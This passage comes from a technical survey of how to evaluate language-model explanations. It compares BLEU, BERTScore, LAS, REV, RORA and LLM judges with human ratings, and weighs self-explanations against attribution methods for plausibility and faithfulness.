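| BLEU-4 | 0.61 | 0 |

The wrong explanation does much better than the correct paraphrase on both versions of the score, although it states the opposite of the reference. The correct paraphrase shares only the word "a" with the reference.

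This also happens with real explanations. One diagram in the study by Clinciu and colleagues shows how harvests and subsidies affect a product's cost, and how cost affects whether people buy it. An explanation that ended "cost then buys??" had median ratings of 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity, and a BLEU-1 of 0.28. An explanation with the top rating of 7 on both criteria had a BLEU-1 of only 0.18.

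The brevity penalty alone can greatly lower a BLEU score. The reference for the accordion example has 23 words. Four of the six words in "Happy people are not angry people" occur in it, which would give a BLEU-1 of 0.67, but the penalty reduces this to 0.04.

ROUGE, a family of scores from text summarisation, also counts shared n-grams. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR can match synonyms as well as identical words. *Tell Me Why* (2024), a paper on explaining public-health fact-checks, points out that ROUGE is poorly suited to reworded explanations because it relies on exact matches. The paper adds scores from natural language inference classifiers, which don't need a reference explanation.

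BLEU has a further problem when the model's answer is wrong. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts label B when the correct label is A. The human reference argues for A, so BLEU will be higher if the model's explanation also argues for A, even though that explanation doesn't support its prediction of B.

### BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning. The language model BERT turns each token (a word or word piece) into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each token in the explanation with the most similar token in the reference. The average similarity of these pairs is the precision. The recall is the same average, but with each reference token paired with the most similar token in the explanation. "Circuit" can therefore get partial credit for resembling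 "track". But every word in the wrong explanation about the race track still has a near-identical partner in the reference, so BERTScore would probably be high for that explanation as well.

BLEURT also builds on BERT, but it learns to predict human ratings of texts. It was first trained on Wikipedia sentences paired with altered copies, where it learned to predict scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, among other signals.

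Clinciu and colleagues compared all these scores with human ratings. In their study, 85 people described three Bayesian networks (diagrams of how events influence one another), and other people rated the descriptions from 1 to 7. The references were descriptions with top ratings on both criteria. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports a similar comparison for generated explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

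| Score | Diagrams, informativeness | Diagrams, clarity | Hate speech, informativeness | Hate speech, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | – | – |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | – | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

BLEURT did best in all four columns, but a correlation of 0.39 still leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Its correlation also varied a lot between diagrams, from 0.25 to 0.58 for informativeness, so the small lead over BERTScore may not mean much. The diagram correlations are probably too high for every score, because Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations on which raters were almost evenly split between good and bad.

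Similarity scores work better for translation than for explanations. *BERTScore* (2019) reports correlations of about 0.64 to 0.75 with human judgements of translations into English. These are a different kind of correlation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap makes sense because two good explanations can give different reasons, while two good translations of a sentence have to mean the same thing.

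The scores may also measure the wrong qualities. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on explanations of common-sense answers. Both scores agreed with the votes on grammar, but not with those on whether an explanation was sufficient or concise.

Schuff and colleagues tested whether systems with very different automatic scores also received different human ratings. They collected 500 ratings for each of seven systems and for the human-written references, using 100 e-SNLI pairs. Workers judged whether the label was correct and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical and included the necessary common sense. The best and worst systems differed by 10.17 points in BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) and 0.31 in BLEURT, but did not differ significantly on any of the four human ratings.

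The references did no better than the systems and ranked in the lower half on every question, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the systems were equally good. The estimated chance that a worker would judge the label correct was lowest for the references. Either many of the references are poor or the workers' ratings were noisy. In both cases, a system's similarity to the references is weak evidence of how convincing people will find its explanations.

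### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Another approach scores an explanation without a reference, by measuring how well it helps someone predict the model's output. Hase and colleagues automated this test, called forward simulation, for free-text explanations by training a second language model, the simulator, to predict the first model's output from the input text and the explanation.

Two things can make the simulator look good without any help from the explanation's reasoning. It may be able to predict the output from the text alone, or the explanation may simply give the answer away. Hase and colleagues deal with the first by measuring the gain from adding the explanation:

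gain = [correct with text and explanation] − [correct with text alone]

Each bracket is 1 if the simulator is correct and 0 if not, so the gain for one text is −1, 0 or 1. To deal with the second problem, they count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average of two averages:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain for leaking explanations + mean gain for non-leaking explanations)

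Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the simulator is right 72 times from the text alone and 88 times with the explanation, a mean gain of 0.18. For the other 10, it is right 6 times from the text alone and 5 times with the explanation, a mean gain of −0.10. LAS is 0.04, although the explanations raised the number of correct predictions from 78 to 93.

The ten non-leaking explanations together count as much as the 90 that leak. This makes LAS unstable when nearly all explanations leak, which is common. Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. Half of the LAS for e-SNLI's human explanations therefore depends on about 3% of them.

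Systems with similar BLEU scores can have very different LAS scores. On e-SNLI, four ways of generating explanations had BLEU scores between 19.4 and 20.9, but their LAS ranged from −15.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The human explanations had a LAS of 4.3.

Hase and colleagues checked the simulator by doing its task themselves for 600 items. The rank correlation between their gains and the simulator's was 0.29. They also had crowd workers rate explanations from 1 to 5, and found that LAS didn't correlate well with the ratings. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the explanation gave away the answer, which LAS adjusts for. On e-SNLI, explanations from which the simulator could predict the label averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.02 average for the others.

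### New information about the label

LAS uses only right and wrong predictions, so it can't distinguish an explanation that makes the simulator slightly more confident from one that makes it certain. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilities instead. Its score measures how much an explanation adds to a sentence that restates the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

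They train two evaluators to predict the label. One sees only the restatement, and the other sees the restatement and the explanation:

REV = log p(label, given restatement and explanation) − log p(label, given restatement)

If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 with natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability to 0.25, REV is −0.69. A score of 0 means the explanation added nothing beyond the restatement.

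REV averaged 0.79 for the human explanations in ECQA and 0.24 for those in CoS-E, which fits the known problems with CoS-E. It averaged 0.08 for e-SNLI, where many explanations follow a template such as "A implies B".

Chen and colleagues had crowd workers judge explanations from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. Workers decided whether each explanation justified the answer and, if so, how much information it added. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the workers did, while LAS swapped two of them. In another test, on 250 GPT-3 explanations, the sign of REV matched people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the answer 80% of the time. That figure is less impressive if people accepted most of the explanations, because a score that was always positive would then do nearly as well.

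A high REV doesn't mean the answer is right or the explanation is true. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model, wrote before answering common-sense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average REV, 0.99 against 0.92. Both models wrote reasons that supported the answers they went on to give, including the wrong ones.

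REV also has trouble with the leakage it was designed to handle. If an evaluator can read the label off the restatement, no explanation can add much. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RORA* on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. For a question about Chuck Norris and a horse, the human explanation gives three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They scored such facts alone, the facts followed by "The answer is True" (or False), a restatement of the question and answer, and the bare answer. Rationale quality (RQ) is similar to LAS, but uses the correct label and does not adjust for leakage.

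| Score | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The answer alone scores higher than the facts that explain it on both REV and RQ. LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation there leaks the answer, so there are no non-leaking explanations to average.

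Jiang and colleagues propose a score called RORA. First, a small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone, and an attribution method finds the words that model relies on. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible label. Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything whose connection to the label changes between versions. The score is the evaluator's log probability for the correct label minus that of a model that sees only the question.

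Jiang and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of explanations by four language models. RORA ranked the models in the same order as people did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last, but so did RQ, which had failed the leakage test badly. Matching the human ranking of four models is therefore weak evidence that a score measures what people value, and the leakage test is better evidence for RORA.

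### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate an explanation directly, given the same instructions as a human rater. This method needs no reference or trained simulator, and the prompt can define any criterion.

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* compares ChatGPT's ratings with those of trained research assistants on explanations of logical reasoning, misinformation and implicit hate speech. The rank correlations for informativeness and clarity ranged from 0.50 to 0.85. The lowest correlation equals BLEURT's best result in the earlier table, although the texts and raters differed. Agreement was weaker for clarity than for informativeness, and for hate speech than for the other two topics.

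ChatGPT usually gave lower ratings than people did. Lower ratings alone don't reduce a rank correlation, because taking one point off every rating leaves the explanations in the same order. But they do matter if researchers use a fixed cutoff, such as keeping only explanations rated at least 4.

A good correlation doesn't rule out bias either. If a judge gives longer explanations higher ratings, and the better explanations in a test set happen to be longer, its ratings will correlate well with people's. The bias will appear only when someone uses the judge to compare a wordy system with a concise one. A judge may also give higher ratings to text in its own style, which is a particular risk when the same model wrote some of the explanations. Sensible checks include comparing explanations of similar length and using judges from several developers.

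When a judge chooses between two explanations, their order can affect the choice too. Suppose explanation A wins 70 of 100 comparisons when the judge reads it first, but only 40 of 100 when the judge reads it second. Averaging the two orders gives A a win rate of 55%, whereas a researcher who tested only the first order would have reported 70%.

The risks grow when developers train a system to get high ratings from a judge. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which concerns language models' accounts of human choices, describes such a system as a rationale generator selected for plausibility, with no guarantee that its reasons are the real ones. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can mislead models as well as people, so a judge's approval isn't independent evidence that the explanation is sound.

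### Scores and the model's own reasoning

Ratings of clarity or acceptability, whether by people or by a model, measure how appealing an explanation is. BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT are meant to predict that appeal from the explanation's similarity to a human-written text. REV, RQ and RORA measure how much information an explanation gives about a label. None of these scores requires access to the model that made the prediction, so someone who knew only the text and the label could write an explanation that scored well on all of them.

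Chen and colleagues report a similar case. They trained a model to write explanations for ECQA after giving it the correct answer, so the explanations couldn't describe how it had reached that answer. These explanations had an average REV of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 for human explanations.

LAS comes closer to measuring the model's reasoning, because the simulator has to predict the model's own output, including its mistakes. But one system that Hase and colleagues tested generates its explanation to fit an output it has already produced, and its LAS on e-SNLI was 4.3, the same as for human explanations. The score shows that an observer can predict the output from the explanation, which is possible even if the model reached that output in a different way.

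*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* suggests a useful control. Researchers can give a separate system the model's inputs and outputs, have it write explanations afterwards, and compare the scores. If the separate system's explanations score just as well, the score doesn't show whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning or only gives a plausible justification for its output.

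A negative gain means that an explanation led the observer to predict the wrong output, but it may not mean that the explanation is a poor account of the model. In Hase and colleagues' check, only 23 of the 85 explanations that misled the simulator also misled the person who took its place.

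## Do language models mark the same words as people?

Two studies of large language models have conflicting results on whether attribution methods or self-explanations are better. Fayyaz and colleagues found that attribution methods mostly matched human rationales better than self-explanations did, and were also more faithful after the models had been trained on the task. Brandl and Eberle, in a May 2026 revision of their study, found self-explanations more faithful than attribution. Differences in their tests may explain much of the conflict.

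### Self-explanations and attribution on three tasks

Fayyaz and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three small open models on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of about 100 short biographies that the models must sort into five medical occupations. In a surgeon's biography, people marked "surgical training" and "MRCS", a surgical qualification. GPT-4 Turbo marked "surgical", "MRCS" and "SpR", a grade of hospital doctor.

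The researchers asked each model for the words that supported the correct label, and told it how many words people had marked. For the open models, they also computed three kinds of attribution scores: attention weights, plain gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input. They then trained these models further on examples of each task (fine-tuning) and repeated the tests. The table shows F1 against the human rationales, with gradient times input as the attribution method.

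| Dataset and model | Self-explanation, before | Gradient × input, before | Self-explanation, after | Gradient × input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| FEVER, Llama-2-7B | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
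| FEVER, Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral-7B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Before fine-tuning, attribution and self-explanations each scored higher in four of the nine comparisons, and they tied in one. After fine-tuning, attribution scored higher in six, self-explanations scored higher in two, and they tied in one. On e-SNLI, fine-tuning raised the attribution scores of all three models but lowered their self-explanation scores. Fine-tuning trained the models to choose labels, and the words they listed when asked for reasons didn't improve with their accuracy.

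Attribution scored higher than self-explanation on FEVER before fine-tuning, mainly because the self-explanations were worse than chance. Gradient times input was itself close to the chance baseline of 0.34.

GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations also scored highest on every dataset, with 0.53 on e-SNLI, 0.43 on FEVER and 0.61 on MedicalBios. These scores were higher than those of any attribution method on any of the open models. Fayyaz and colleagues had no attribution scores for GPT-4 Turbo, so we can't tell whether attribution would have matched people even better on a stronger model.

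### Masking the marked words

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the words that each explanation marked and counted how often the model's label changed. They call this percentage the flip rate. These are the flip rates after fine-tuning, with the best of the three attribution methods in each row:

| Dataset and model | Self-explanation | Best attribution | Human rationale | Random words | All words |
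|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral-7B | 16% | 50% | 50% | 27% | 69% |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2-7B | 33% | 47% | 50% | 27% | 57% |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B | 22% | 46% | 51% | 28% | 81% |
| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 7% | 12% | 19% | 5% | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama-2-7B | 8% | 12% | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| FEVER, Llama-3-8B | 11% | 14% | 18% | 9% | 30% |
| MedicalBios, Mistral-7B | 9% | 17% | 14% | 3% | 85% |
| MedicalBios, Llama-2-7B | 14% | 17% | 20% | 5% | 73% |
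| MedicalBios, Llama-3-8B | 16% | 19% | 22% | 1% | 73% |

Choosing the best of three methods gives attribution an advantage, but gradient times input alone also beat the self-explanations in all nine rows. Some gaps are tiny. On MedicalBios, the difference between 16% and 19% for Llama-3-8B comes from about three biographies.

Two of the self-explanations on e-SNLI did worse than random words. This may be partly because the models didn't always follow instructions. They sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text and so couldn't be masked. If a list has only one usable word, masking it will usually flip fewer labels than masking two random words, even if that one word is well chosen.

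Masking the human rationale did at least as well as every other method in eight of the nine rows. The people who marked those words knew nothing about the models, but they identified the words that mattered to a model better than the model's own list did.

### Sentiment, forced labour and climate claims

Brandl and Eberle used newer open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The models labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change.

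The models' self-explanations agreed with human rationales much more on English sentiment, where kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, than on climate claims, where it was 0.12 to 0.24. People didn't agree well with each other on the climate claims either. Their kappa was 0.36, so the models reached between a third and two thirds of human agreement there.

These results are closer to those of Fayyaz and colleagues than they look. If an explanation and a person mark the same number of words in a text, kappa can be worked out from F1 and the F1 of random words:

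kappa = (F1 − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives GPT-4 Turbo a kappa of 0.50 on MedicalBios, 0.35 on e-SNLI and 0.14 on FEVER, though these values are approximate because they are calculated from average scores. The MedicalBios figure is in the range that Brandl and Eberle report for sentiment, and the FEVER figure is in their range for climate claims. Both studies therefore suggest that models mark roughly the same words as people when a few words reveal the label, but often mark different words when they have to compare a claim with evidence.

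The conflict is about faithfulness. Brandl and Eberle found that the words in a self-explanation influenced the model's output more than the words attribution ranked highest did. They didn't run this test on the climate claims, the task on which models and people agreed least.

### Why the two studies disagree about faithfulness

One difference is how Brandl and Eberle ordered the words in a self-explanation. A self-explanation lists words without ranking them, but some faithfulness tests need a ranking because they add or remove words one at a time. They used a greedy ordering, which puts the word with the largest effect on the model first, then the word that adds most to that effect, and so on.

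Suppose a self-explanation lists "plot", "funny" and "warm" as evidence for a positive review, and the test adds these words one at a time to an empty text. The model's probability of "positive" is 0.90 with "warm" alone, 0.95 with "warm" and "funny", and 0.96 with all three. The average in this greedy order is 0.94. If "plot" comes first, the same three words might give probabilities of 0.52, 0.86 and 0.96, which average 0.78.

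A greedy ordering uses the model's own responses to arrange the self-explanation's words, and the test then scores the arrangement by those same responses. This gives the self-explanation an advantage over an attribution method, which has to rely on its own ranking. Putting the self-explanation's words in random order removes the advantage, and greedily reordering the top attribution words gives it to both methods.

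Attribution methods are also at a disadvantage because they often give high scores to formatting tokens, such as line breaks and the markers that separate parts of a prompt. Brandl and Eberle found that such tokens received much of the attribution. If six of a method's top ten tokens are formatting, only four can be evidence from the review. The scores may be accurate, since a model may use a line break to collect information from the words before it. But no person would mark a line break as a reason for a label, and removing it may not change the model's answer.

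The studies also treated wrong answers differently. Brandl and Eberle analysed only texts that the model had labelled correctly, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues kept every text. Before fine-tuning, the open models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested labelled only 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, about the same as guessing among three labels. Excluding wrong answers would have removed most of that dataset, but including them means that many of the explanations are for labels the model chose for no good reason.

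Some of these models gave most inputs the same label. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs. Before fine-tuning, masking every word in the text changed none of the e-SNLI labels from Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B. No explanation can do well on a flip test with such a model, because the model's label doesn't depend on the words.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had a milder version of this problem in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. When they masked every word in the titles of food recalls, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, labelled every title "biological". It had already given about 30% of the titles that label, so masking every word could not change those labels.

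Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their models to get around this problem, but fine-tuning changes what the test measures. Their results on MedicalBios before fine-tuning are the closest match to Brandl and Eberle's set-up, and the open models were already right 83% to 90% of the time there. Llama-3-8B's self-explanations flipped 37% of labels on that dataset, compared with 29% for the best attribution method. Attribution did better for the other two models, flipping 30% of labels compared with 19% for Mistral-7B, and 37% compared with 21% for Llama-2-7B.

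The newest of the three open models, on a task it could do without extra training, gave the same result as Brandl and Eberle's models. One model on about 100 texts is not conclusive evidence, but it suggests that both studies could be right about different situations. Self-explanations may be the better choice for a capable chatbot used without fine-tuning, and attribution for a small model fine-tuned as a classifier.

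### Copying people or describing the model

Randl and colleagues got results closer to Brandl and Eberle's. They tested Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 200 recall titles and on short passages from 200 film reviews. The models gave as many phrases as people had marked, and the researchers measured how well the models' marks correlated with people's in each text.

On the recall titles, where the evidence is often one word such as "salmonella", both the self-explanations and gradient times input correlated with the human marks. On the film reviews, only the self-explanations did, though the model marked exactly the words that people had marked in some reviews and none of them in others.

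When Randl and colleagues masked words to test faithfulness, attribution did no better than self-explanations. Human rationales also did well, as they did in the fine-tuned models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested. Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate human judgement. A model trained on many reviews and discussions of reviews can predict which words a person would pick. If the classifier also relies on those words, the prediction will pass a masking test, even if the model has no access to how it reached its answer.

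In their follow-up study, *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) on three tasks. They concluded that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement but don't fully follow the model's decision process. They describe a list of extracted words as the model's "guess" at an explanation.

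The imitation argument fits the evidence, but these tests can't confirm it. A model that could report which words it used would give the same list as a model imitating people, whenever the words it used were the ones people mark. To tell the two apart, researchers need to find texts where the model relies on something people wouldn't mark, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and check whether the self-explanation includes it.

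Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had already found that explanation methods can be about equally faithful and still disagree. They asked ChatGPT to label 100 film-review sentences and score every word from −1 to 1. When it chose the label before scoring the words, its scores matched LIME's on comprehensiveness (both 0.27) and were close on sufficiency (0.22 against LIME's 0.20). Yet ChatGPT's self-explanations, LIME and a method that deletes one word at a time all ranked the words quite differently.

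This study didn't use human rationales, so it can't show which of the rankings people would have preferred. The faithfulness scores may also have been too crude to separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues couldn't see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence, and deleting a single word rarely changed the number it gave. The word scores were also coarse, because when ChatGPT scored the words before choosing a label, it used on average fewer than three different values per sentence, for sentences of about 18 words.

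Asking for an explanation also changed the model's answers. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label, but between 80% and 88% when it also gave an explanation. The explanation therefore comes from a slightly different classifier from the one a user gets by asking for the label alone.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. One of their reasons is that language models can react strongly to small changes in the input, so a changed answer may not mean that the masked words were important. This is a fair objection to comparing flip rates of 14% and 17%, but it is harder to apply to e-SNLI after fine-tuning, where masking random words flipped about 27% of labels and masking the best attribution words flipped nearly half.

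### Does agreement grow with model size?

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, found that LIME explanations of larger models don't agree more with human rationales. They compared four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a classifier descended from BERT, and measured the IOU between LIME's top words and the human rationale on 100 texts from each dataset.

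| Model size | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI IOU | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.282 | 33.1% | 0.233 |
| Small | 92.2% | 0.259 | 33.6% | 0.231 |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.254 | 35.9% | 0.235 |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.256 | 37.8% | 0.230 |

The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, at 0.778 on e-SNLI and 0.391 on CoS-E, compared with 0.726 and 0.304 for the smallest. LIME's explanations therefore seemed to become more faithful as the models grew, without agreeing any more closely with human rationales.

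Heyen and colleagues take the flat IOU as a sign that LIME doesn't capture what the models are doing. That would follow only if a more accurate model had to use more of the words people mark. A model could instead improve by using other words, or by combining the same words better. An accurate explanation of it would then agree with people no more than before. The range of models is also narrow, since the largest has 304 million parameters and is barely more accurate than the smallest on e-SNLI.

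Self-explanations show a different pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, for counterfactual explanations. In these, a model edits a text as little as possible to change its own label, so it might change "dull" to "engaging" in a negative review. The edited words show what the model treats as evidence.

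The researchers measured the share of edits that fell on words people had marked, and how often the edited text really changed the model's label. These are averages over three prompts:

| Model | Film reviews, edits on marked words | Film reviews, label changed | e-SNLI, edits on marked words | e-SNLI, label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 33% | 4% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama, 70B | 50% | 89% | 51% | 89% |
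| Qwen, 1.5B | 30% | 12% | 34% | 51% |
| Qwen, 72B | 59% | 87% | 50% | 94% |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between model size and the share of edits on marked words was 0.78. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models' explanations use evidence closer to what people use. But the smallest models mostly failed at the task, and a model that can't write a working edit will change words more or less at random. People marked about 27% of the words in e-SNLI, so the smallest Llama model's share of 26% is probably close to chance. Some of the rise may come from larger models being better at editing, whatever evidence they use to classify.

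The measure also counts only precision, so a model that changes just one word scores 100% if people marked that word. This makes sense for an explanation meant to be a minimal edit, but it means the percentages can't be compared with the F1 scores of word lists.

There is some evidence that self-explanations from much newer models are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and found that their explanations helped predict their behaviour. This supports Brandl and Eberle's view of faithfulness, but the paper didn't compare marked words with human rationales, so it doesn't show whether newer models mark more of the words that people mark.

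### Prompting for human-like evidence

The prompt can also raise agreement with people. In one version of their test, Kalyvas and colleagues first asked the model to list the words that had caused its label, then told it to change only those words. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this prompt produced the highest share of edits on words that people had marked.

They write in their discussion that the prompt lowered faithfulness, but their full results are more mixed. The prompt changed the model's label more often than the plainest prompt did in 11 of the 20 combinations, and the average rates were about the same (63% against 62%). It did somewhat worse than the third prompt, which kept the original classification in the conversation and averaged 65%.

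The clearest support for their concern comes from the three largest Qwen models. On both datasets, asking these models for the words first brought their edits closer to the human rationales but made the edits less likely to change the label. For the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of edits on marked words rose from 43% to 60%, while the share of edited reviews that changed the model's label fell from 92% to 82%.

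## Do plausible explanations also score as faithful?

Researchers score several attribution methods on the same model, once for plausibility, measured by agreement with human rationales, and once for faithfulness, then compare the two rankings. In some studies the most plausible method is the least faithful, and in others the rankings nearly match.

### Three methods on seven datasets

DeYoung and colleagues published both kinds of score for attention, gradients and LIME. They used a recurrent network (an LSTM) on the two datasets with the longest texts and added BERT to it on the other five. Spearman's rank correlation shows how well the two rankings match. For n methods, let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. Then:

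ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

On FEVER, LIME ranks first by AUPRC, attention second and gradients third. LIME also ranks first by comprehensiveness, but gradients rank second and attention third. The differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The last two columns of the table give ρ for all seven datasets. For sufficiency, the lowest score ranks first.

| Dataset | AUPRC order, best first | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | LIME | ρ, AUPRC and comprehensiveness | ρ, AUPRC and sufficiency |
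|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Attention, gradient, LIME | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| BoolQ | Attention, LIME, gradient | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Movie Reviews | Attention, gradient, LIME | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | −1 | −0.5 |
| FEVER | LIME, attention, gradient | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MultiRC | Attention, gradient, LIME | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | −1 | −0.5 |
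| CoS-E | Attention, gradient, LIME | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | −1 | −0.5 |
| e-SNLI | LIME, gradient, attention | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the methods by comprehensiveness instead of agreement with human rationales fully reverses their order on three datasets, leaves it unchanged on one and partly changes it on the other three. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention matches human rationales more closely, while gradients and LIME find more of the words the model depends on.

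Three methods are too few for a firm conclusion. They can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in six. Across seven datasets, three or more such reversals would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

Some rankings also compare methods that did little or no better than random, as with the AUPRC scores on CoS-E. On BoolQ and Evidence Inference, the classifier was poor, and removing the top words hardly changed its output whichever method chose them. All three methods beat random scores on both AUPRC and comprehensiveness only on Movie Reviews, MultiRC and e-SNLI. The AUPRC and comprehensiveness rankings are fully reversed on two of those datasets and identical on the third.

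The reversals also depend on the faithfulness measure. No dataset shows a full reversal with sufficiency, and the average ρ is 0.07, compared with −0.36 for comprehensiveness. On Movie Reviews, the three methods nearly tied, with sufficiency scores between 0.093 and 0.112.

### More methods and more models

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) found much more agreement in a larger comparison, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They measured plausibility by mean average precision (MAP), which is closely related to AUPRC. For faithfulness, they masked the top 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation, because performance fell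 sooner.

Gradient methods produce a number for every dimension of a token's numerical representation, and researchers have to combine these into one score. Atanasova and colleagues tried both the average and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. For gradient times input with BERT on e-SNLI, the average gave explanations that were less plausible and less faithful. MAP was 0.356 with the average and 0.624 with the norm, while the masking score, which is lower for more faithful explanations, was 57.0 with the average and 37.1 with the norm.

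The evaluation covered nine versions of six explanation methods. Several are near-duplicates, and including them all would make the plausibility and faithfulness rankings look more alike than they are. The correlations below therefore use one version each of five methods: Shapley values, LIME, occlusion (replacing one token at a time with a blank value), plain gradients, and gradient times input.

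| Model | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| LSTM | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two random rankings of five methods would have a ρ of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, so eight such results out of nine are unlikely to be luck, even though the nine comparisons aren't independent. In those eight cases, the most plausible method was also the most faithful one, or within three points of it on the masking score. The exception is the convolutional network on film reviews, where LIME was the most plausible method but had a masking score of 59.1, compared with 49.2 for gradient times input.

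The plausibility and faithfulness rankings agree mostly because the two gradient methods usually beat the other three on both criteria. The order among the other three often changed between criteria. On e-SNLI with BERT, for example, LIME was the least plausible of the five methods but more faithful than occlusion and Shapley values. That comparison may contain an error, because the published score and standard deviation for Shapley values are identical to those of the random baseline.

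For BERT on film reviews, the high correlation also does little to show which methods are good. The best masking score of any version was 49.1, compared with 49.3 for the random baseline, so no method was clearly faithful. The ranking mostly separates methods that were about as good as random from methods that were worse.

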